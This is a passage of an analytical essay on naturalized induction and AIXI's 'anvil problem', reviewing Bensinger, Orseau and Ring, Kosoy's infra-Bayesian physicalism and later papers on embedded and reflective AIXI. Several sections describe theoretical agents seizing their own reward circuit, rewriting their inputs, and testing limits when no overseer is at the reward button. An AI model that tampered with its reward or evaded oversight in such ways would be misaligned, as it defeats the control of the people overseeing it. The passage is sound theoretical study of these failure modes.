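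V_V suggested that the Gödel machine might represent itself in this way. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself after proving the change beneficial. But Orseau and Ring had argued in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that it cannot predict, even in principle, that people will update its code or memory from outside. Its designers could add a special procedure for accepting new code from others, but that would cover only one kind of outside interference.

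Two other readers objected to limits on what an AI can believe. Bensinger had written that, in practice, people want an AI that is a physicalist. One reader, kokotajlod, worried that this would stop the AI from considering that the world might be a simulation run in a universe with quite different laws. Bensinger answered that a naturalized agent should in principle be able to consider anything a human can, with tiny priors for the stranger ideas. In practice, its hypothesis space might have to be narrower than a human's, because its designers must be able to check the prior before they switch the agent on.

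Another reader, glomerulus, replied that an AI can recover from a prior that is slightly too high, but not from a prior of zero. An AI could start out 99% sure that the sky is orange and soon learn better. Seven independent observations that are each twice as likely under a blue sky would multiply the odds for blue by 128, enough to outweigh initial odds of 99 to 1 against it. Bensinger was concerned about hypotheses that have no obvious measure of complexity, such as "the irreducible witch down the street did it". This concern is a fair reply when a hypothesis makes no definite predictions, because evidence then cannot correct its prior. It is a weaker reply to kokotajlod's simulation, which could have definite laws.

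### Whether Orseau and Ring had already removed the boundary

Orseau and Ring published their theory the year before the series began, and it describes an agent that the environment can modify, destroy and even compute. They score an agent's initial program by what happens after someone places it in the world:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

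The designers choose only the first state, π₁, which is a program of limited length. After that, πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the world has become at time *t*. The distribution ρ describes the environment and gives the probability of each next state, given all the earlier ones. The utility *u* scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value. Unlike Hutter's formula for AIXI, this formula does not pick the best action in every cycle, because the environment carries out the agent's computations along with everything else.

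Their example is a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Part of the pattern is a "heart", and the utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. If successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a program whose heart lasts two steps scores 3/4, and one whose heart lasts forever scores 1. A good program may have to learn about gliders and avoid them.

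Readers asked Yudkowsky on Facebook whether this theory had already solved his problem, and there is a copy of the exchange under *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. Yudkowsky thought the theory was still basically Cartesian because it modelled the environment as a Turing machine with a special tape for the agent and contained no bridging laws. Joshua Fox objected that the tape was only an aid to discussion. The paper supports him, since the environment uses the agent's tape "just like any other working-memory tape".

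Tsvi BT agreed that the formula was not Cartesian, because after the first step the environment can do whatever its rules prescribe. But he called it almost useless in practice, since maximising the value amounts to solving the whole problem of building a good AI. He also complained that the utility depends only on the agent's part of the world. Orseau and Ring do allow the utility to depend on more than that, as a theorist can define ρ so that the later states include the entire environment.

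Yudkowsky replied that letting the environment alter the agent does not begin to explain how an agent represents itself within a universe. He thought the paper stated the challenge validly but saw no progress in its equation. He seems to have been wrong about the tape but right about induction, because the formula lets a theorist rank agents from outside, given a distribution over environments, but does not explain how an agent inside would form hypotheses about its own hardware. Orseau and Ring say that they avoid the problem of self-reference by selecting the best program, which may or may not reason about itself, and they admit that they know far too little about ρ.

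### Later attempts at a formal theory

Squark, the commenter who had proposed starting an agent with an innate model of reality, tried to specify such a distribution. Squark (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, begins with a rough model of a universe that contains the agent, for instance as a computer with sensory registers. A hypothesis *H* then gets the weight

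$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1-e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

where *L*(*H*) is its length in bits, *t*(*H*) is how long it agrees with the innate model, and *t* is how long the designer expects that model to hold. If *t* is 1,000 steps, a hypothesis that breaks with the model after 10 steps keeps about 1% of its Solomonoff weight. One that breaks with it after 1,000 steps keeps 63%, and one that never does keeps all of it.

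The agent can therefore be an ordinary mechanism in the world and still learn that its first picture of the world was wrong. But a hypothesis that contradicts the innate model from the start gets a weight of zero, which is the error glomerulus called fatal. Squark also identified a "weak anvil problem". If the innate model does not allow for the destruction of the agent's machine, the agent faces a crisis when it discovers that it is mortal. It is unclear what the agent will then believe, but it might decide that the ghost of its machine will behave at random.

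Researchers described the problem more carefully in two MIRI publications, without claiming to solve it. In a 2015 follow-up to the series, Nate Soares separated the problem of predicting a world that contains the predictor from that of achieving complex goals in such a world. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), placed both problems in a wider set that includes how an agent can trust the successors it builds.

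Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that bridge rules make Cartesian hypotheses hard to learn. A physical theory has no special place for an observer, so a Cartesian agent must add a bridge rule that describes where it is and how physical states become observations. Solomonoff induction would make only a limited number of extra mistakes because of this addition, but practical learners can do much worse. For example, an agent rewarded only for entering the correct 20-bit password may need about a million attempts.

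Their hypotheses cover both the state of the physical world and the outputs of all possible programs. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Suppose the agent does not know whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Because the lamp's state depends on the output, the universe must in effect be running the program. Under another hypothesis, the lamp may be on or off whatever the output is, so the universe need not be running the program. The agent locates itself by applying the same test to its own source code, which shows the inputs on which the universe runs that code. This formalizes the step that Yudkowsky found missing from UDT.

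The test does not work with ordinary probabilities. Kosoy explains that the universe would always count as running "2 + 2", because no state of the world is compatible with a result other than 4. The agent has to be uncertain about a program's output in a way that no single probability captures. Infra-Bayesianism, an extension of Bayesian reasoning, allows this by using sets of probability distributions and judging each policy by the worst case in the set. It also suits an agent that is smaller than its universe and so cannot hold a complete description of that universe.

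Kosoy considers the strongest objection to be about values. The theory requires agents to obey a "monotonicity principle", under which it can never be worse for the universe to run more computations. If an agent cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and a green room, having both must be at least as good as having one, and having one must be at least as good as having neither. The agent cannot prefer non-existence to the red room, however terrible the room is. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome. Many people would disagree, and Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know" when a reader asked how the theory could then model humans.

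This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to describe agents in general, though it counts against the account of preferences more than against the method of finding programs in the world. About a year after publication, Kosoy still called the theory her best guess about naturalized induction. She had found no new problems with it but had made little progress on the open ones, and every solution she knew to the conflict with human preferences required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. Several readers said they couldn't judge the theory because of the mathematics.

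Kosoy's later work has mostly been about how infra-Bayesian agents learn, which any practical version of the theory would need to address. In May 2024 she wrote about linear bandits, a simple class of repeated choices, and in April 2025 she announced a paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory.

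## AIXI: whether an ideal learner can foresee its own destruction

AIXI resembles Alice, but it has unlimited computing power and a hypothesis for every computable Everett. In the fourth post of his series, Bensinger argued that AIXI shares Alice's blind spot, and that neither more data nor faster hardware would remove it. He described three symptoms of this blind spot in that post and examined possible solutions in the last one, *The Problem with AIXI*.

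### Three symptoms

Bensinger calls the first symptom immortalism. Suppose someone finds a portal to a universe with unlimited computing power, builds AIXI there and rewards it for scientific discoveries. It does better than any human scientist, so its makers let it design its own experiments, and it drops an anvil on its hardware to see what happens. The anvil problem, on Bensinger's account, is that AIXI compares predictions about what it will observe after the impact but has no hypothesis in which its observations end.

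Preference solipsism means that AIXI's goals are only about its inputs. Bensinger illustrates it with AIXItl, which could learn about its own body from its shadow, the dent it leaves in a wall, or a file cabinet full of its specifications. It would eventually find the circuit that registers rewards. It would then get more reward by setting that circuit directly than by doing what its programmers wanted. AIXItl would be making no mistake by its own standards, unlike an addict who wishes to stop taking a drug. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had considered four AIXI-like agents with a "delusion box" that let them rewrite their own inputs. Only the agent that sought knowledge did not use the box constantly.

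The remaining symptom is that AIXI fails to improve itself. It might know all the physics of its computer and still treat the computer the way Descartes treated the pineal gland, as the place where mind and world exchange signals. It would not infer that a flat battery stops its thinking or that some change to the hardware would improve its thinking. It also cannot contain a full model of itself, because its hypotheses are all programs and no program can compute AIXI. AIXItl is computable, but it cannot fully model itself either, because it is longer than the *l* bits it allows its hypotheses.

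Bensinger grants that an agent can have some of these symptoms without being Cartesian. The clearest example is preference solipsism, since a naturalized agent that cared only about its inputs would seize the circuit too. The commenter jimrandomh thought any agent with such goals was beyond repair, but saw no reason to build one on Solomonoff's method. jimrandomh argued that an agent whose goals are about a world model can find itself in that model, and that the hard part is defining the goals. Other readers doubted that anyone knew how to score the state of an arbitrary program, or how an agent could locate itself in one. Goals about the world would remove the motive for rewriting inputs, but the agent would still need a way to identify which part of the world it is.

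### Training AIXI to avoid danger

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first supposes that AIXI only lacks data, and suggests a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and reports each one as a 0 or a 1. Rob accepts that AIXItl could learn to predict the scanner. But it would still assume that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories, because it is defined that way. It could foresee that a magnet would change the scanner's reports without foreseeing that the magnet would corrupt its memory. Rob's answer fits AIXI's formula as written, in which each "max" stands for a choice made by an AIXI that still exists and has its record intact.

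One of the three anonymous AIXI researchers who read Bensinger's drafts pointed out that AIXI can still represent a lot of damage. Suppose that after cycle 718 the command for the left arm moves the right arm. That is a computable environment, so AIXI already has a hypothesis for it and will see the wrong arm move. The same goes for any computable change to its sensors. AIXI can therefore represent damage to its body and senses, but not to the part that remembers and decides.

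Xia next turns to Hutter's suggestion that a human could watch AIXI and control its reward with a button. The human could lower the reward a little whenever AIXI lifts an anvil or approaches a volcano. Rob replies that some dangers give no warning. He adds that punishing AIXI for going near cliffs is fine if its job is to cure cancer, but not if its job is to rescue climbers. AIXI also can't learn to leave its memory alone if tampering makes it forget the punishment.

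Rob has three further objections:

- AIXI would learn what its programmers consider dangerous, and would ignore any threat that it expected them to miss.
- It might suspect that a large reward lies at the foot of the cliff, and accept some small punishments to find out.
- It would notice hands moving towards the button before each punishment, and test the edge when nobody was there.

Xia proposes making the threatened punishment about as large as all the reward AIXI could ever earn. Rob answers that the threat might then determine everything AIXI does, and that the plan relies on a human deceiving an extraordinarily good predictor.

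Children need supervision too. The commenter Cyan remarked that their own children would have died of such mistakes long ago without their parents' precautions. Bensinger agreed, and said that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a concept of death and eventually formed one. His point about the unattended button is the strongest of his objections, because human adults stay away from cliffs without supervision.

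Xia's best proposal is that AIXI could learn from experience that a broken motor gives its actions less influence over its rewards. Rob replies that AIXI might expect total destruction to be different, perhaps allowing it to lift heavy objects by telekinesis once its clumsy body is out of the way. The commenter Tyrrell_McAllister asked why AIXI would favour this idea over the rival idea that smashing a certain brain makes the future harder to steer. People believe in an afterlife on poor evidence, but Solomonoff's method should weigh evidence better than they do. The objection is good because every partial injury supports the simple rule that damage reduces control, and telekinesis requires an exception to that rule.

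The commenter itaibn0 made the case more concrete by describing a single AIXI that runs on machines in several cities and shares data between them. It could destroy one machine, find that it no longer sees or acts in that city, and infer that destroying the others would have the same effect. Itaibn0 claimed only that this agent could handle the prospect of death, and set aside cases such as cutting the cables between the machines.

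Another reader, dankane, imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's. Bensinger found this plausible but said that AIXI would treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot, and that people are more careful with themselves than with their tools. Dankane answered that AIXI would still expect to lose its influence on the world if BRAIN broke, which seems reason enough for care. An irreplaceable tool deserves nearly as much protection as a self. Treating BRAIN as a tool rather than a self would matter mainly for changes that alter how BRAIN thinks without stopping it.

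### Changing what AIXI can believe

The later repairs change AIXI's beliefs or planning instead of its training. Xia points out that the simplest AIXI ignores all rewards after a fixed cycle, its time horizon, and suggests that this effectively makes it mortal. Rob rightly answers that the programmer chooses the horizon in advance, and an anvil can fall before it. Hutter in any case preferred versions that give later rewards less weight. Xia then proposes deleting every hypothesis on which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death. Rob rightly doubts that anyone could write down, pixel by pixel, every picture a camera might record just before its destruction.

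Xia also proposes running AIXI in a simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body breaks. Rob objects that AIXI might fear hell too much to test this belief, in which case a large falsehood would stay in its world model and might distort its other beliefs. If it does investigate, it will discover that its makers staged the hell, and it will lose the fear. Rob's argument is informal, but Xia has no good reply to it.

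The next proposal lets programs print a third symbol, 2, to stand for death. Rob objects that the label changes nothing, because AIXI would expect more 0s and 1s after the 2. Xia therefore removes all programs that print anything else after a 2, and notes that adding programs that halt would work just as well. AIXI now has hypotheses in which experience ends, so Rob has to show that it would not believe them.

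His argument depends on program length. A program that reproduces all of AIXI's observations so far and halts when the anvil lands needs an extra instruction compared with a version that keeps printing. If that instruction adds 10 bits, the halting program starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. Both programs predict everything before the impact equally well, so the data never change this ratio. Only the end of AIXI's observations could favour the halting program, and AIXI cannot observe that.

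One reader asked why a halting program can always be shortened, and another answered that one can delete its halt state and redirect every step that led there to some other state. The program may then print garbage after the impact, but it behaves the same until then.

Xia objects that a Solomonoff inductor which sees 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 will expect 2 and then perhaps zeros forever, so it can predict a lasting change. Rob replies that experiences before an accident don't count down like this. Someone who keeps getting burned and cut while trying to use a toaster one morning does not conclude that making toast will end the universe. He argues that AIXI would find its own death about as far-fetched as that conclusion.

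### Whether a program that stops must be longer

Cyan, a practising statistician, expected the opposite result. Cyan reasoned that after enough experience, AIXI's shortest surviving programs should describe a physical world that includes its computer. A program that predicts the computer will keep working after it is crushed must exempt it from the laws that govern everything else, which makes the program longer. Itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI gives much weight must treat the computer as special anyway, because the program has to print exactly what reaches AIXI's inputs. Cyan answered that picking out an object is different from exempting it from physics.

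The two length arguments are compatible because they count against different programs. Suppose a program simulates a laboratory and prints the voltages in a camera cable, and the impact destroys the cable. Cyan's argument counts against a program that keeps printing normal pictures of the laboratory, because it would need a new rule to produce them, while Rob's counts against a program with a special instruction to halt. The shortest program might print stray voltages from the rubble, or search for the cable forever and print nothing. Rob's comparison doesn't determine which of these would happen, because it assumes that stopping always takes an extra instruction.

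The number of bits a halt instruction adds to a program also depends on the universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) explains that changing the machine alters the number of errors made in predicting a computable sequence only by a constant, but a single extra error may destroy an agent holding an anvil.

Xia suggests that one of AIXI's programs simulates a person like Rob, who understands brains and anvils, and that AIXI could learn to rely on it. As a second defence, Bensinger told Cyan that AIXI can consider every hypothesis about what the world contains (a physical hypothesis) but not every hypothesis about where in that world the reasoner is (an indexical hypothesis). AIXI can simulate a scientist who knows that he is a brain, but none of its programs represents AIXI itself as "me". He added that AIXI could in principle use the advice of simulated experts,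 but would probably give those experts too little prior weight.

V_V replied by describing a kind of program that seems to fill the gap. It accepts one more action from AIXI, then ignores all later ones and hands control to a subroutine called AGENT, which represents a physical machine in the simulated world. If AIXI's last effective action drops an anvil on AGENT, the program predicts poor rewards. AGENT can only be a computable approximation of AIXI, but V_V doubted that this was a severe problem. As in V_V's earlier argument about irreversible errors, the harder question was how AIXI would come to give such programs a high weight. V_V suggested innate priors and tutoring, which seem to work for humans.

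V_V's programs serve the same practical purpose as an indexical hypothesis without containing the word "me". Rob's claim that AIXI has no notion of its dependence on hardware is therefore too strong, and the remaining dispute is over prior weights.

### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent an ending without Xia's halting programs, because its hypotheses already include programs that keep running without producing more output, which makes the probabilities sum to less than 1. Another of the anonymous researchers said one could read this shortfall as a belief in death. The researcher put the prior probability of dying in cycle *t* at about 2 to the power of minus *K*(*t*), where *K*(*t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *t*. The researcher thought suitable experience could bring the probability arbitrarily close to 1, and that this deserved a formal proof or disproof.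 Years later, Cole Wyeth of the University of Waterloo also pointed to the silent programs in a comment. Wyeth added that the probability of an ending eventually approaches zero, though an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turned this reading into a definition. The probability of death after a history *h* and an action *a* is whatever the environment ν leaves over when one has added up the probabilities of all possible inputs *e*:

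$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a)$$

If only two inputs are possible, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no more inputs never acts again, because its policy maps histories that end in an input to actions. Martin and colleagues proved that a reward-maximising agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

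This makes the scale of the rewards important. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change them because the reward for death stays at zero. An agent that already knows its environment will avoid certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1 and some other action promises a positive total. If all rewards are negative, it will seek certain death whenever it can. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, though they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

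AIXI does not know its environment, and surviving misleads it about the danger. Suppose it gives equal weight to a safe environment and to a risky one that is identical except for a 10% chance of death in each cycle. After 20 cycles of survival, the risky environment's weight is 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the safe one's. AIXI now gives the risky environment a probability of about 11% and estimates its chance of dying in the next cycle at about 1%, even if the true figure is still 10%. Only its own death would be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the danger goes to zero in the long run, whatever the true danger is.

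They also give an example in which AIXI stays cautious. One action is always safe, and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. If AIXI never jumps, it has no experience of surviving danger that would weaken its belief that jumping would kill it. But it must first get that belief from either its prior or what it has learned about other falling objects.

Bensinger was therefore wrong that AIXI has no hypothesis in which its experience ends, unless its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. His underlying worry still holds, because AIXI cannot learn by trial and error that it is fragile, and each lucky escape makes it more confident that it will survive.

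### Versions of AIXI that are part of their world

Wyeth also reported that Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. AIXI could use its own camera to watch itself act and form a model of its hardware, much as someone writing a note can see their hand and read the words on the paper. Wyeth made an exception for the part that produces and stores the actions, which is the part Rob's argument is about.

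One possible repair is to redefine how AIXI behaves when its past actions are not the ones it would have chosen. Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that this may be enough in practice. In Wyeth's version, AIXI compares what its body did with what it would have chosen. If someone has tampered with the machine, the two will differ, and AIXI can learn that the world can interfere with its decisions.

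A full theory has to deal with agents that are too complex for their own hypotheses to describe. In the dialogue, Rob says that two identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that if AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment lies outside the class the first AIXI considers. This matters for the anvil problem because people learn about death from others. The commenter matheist proposed letting several AIXItls read one another's inputs and then dropping an anvil on one of them. The survivors would receive garbage from the broken machine and might infer that the same could happen to them. Another reader had already objected that a twin's destruction is just one more input to the witness, whose own inputs continue. That is true, but the witness can still generalise if a short program explains both machines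 in the same way.

Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies the most direct way to model AIXI as part of its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts its inputs but takes its actions as given from outside. "Joint AIXI" applies Solomonoff's method to actions and inputs together, as one sequence that a single set of laws might produce, so its past actions also count as evidence about which world it is in.

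Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI's probability never falls below the weight it gives to the short program that copies each action as the reward. The harmful sequences are uncomputable, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

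Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI eventually predict any deterministic, computable environment correctly, no matter how an adversary picks the actions, provided that the inputs never stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance. Rescaling also removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death, so the rescaled learner assigns probability 1 to its inputs continuing.

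Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers published in 2015. It can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. The oracle answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with this oracle can include itself among its hypotheses, so it can model a twin or its own future choices. An algorithm can also approximate reflective AIXI, with the approximation improving the longer it runs.

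*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defined Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own behaviour and plans only one step ahead. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) later combined the joint treatment of actions and inputs with reflective oracles.

Reflective AIXI answers the objection that AIXI is not in its own hypothesis space, but an agent that can represent itself may still not give the right weight to its own destruction. Reflective AIXI also still has unlimited computing power, so a faster chip would not help it. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main limitation and leave open how it would treat self-improvement.
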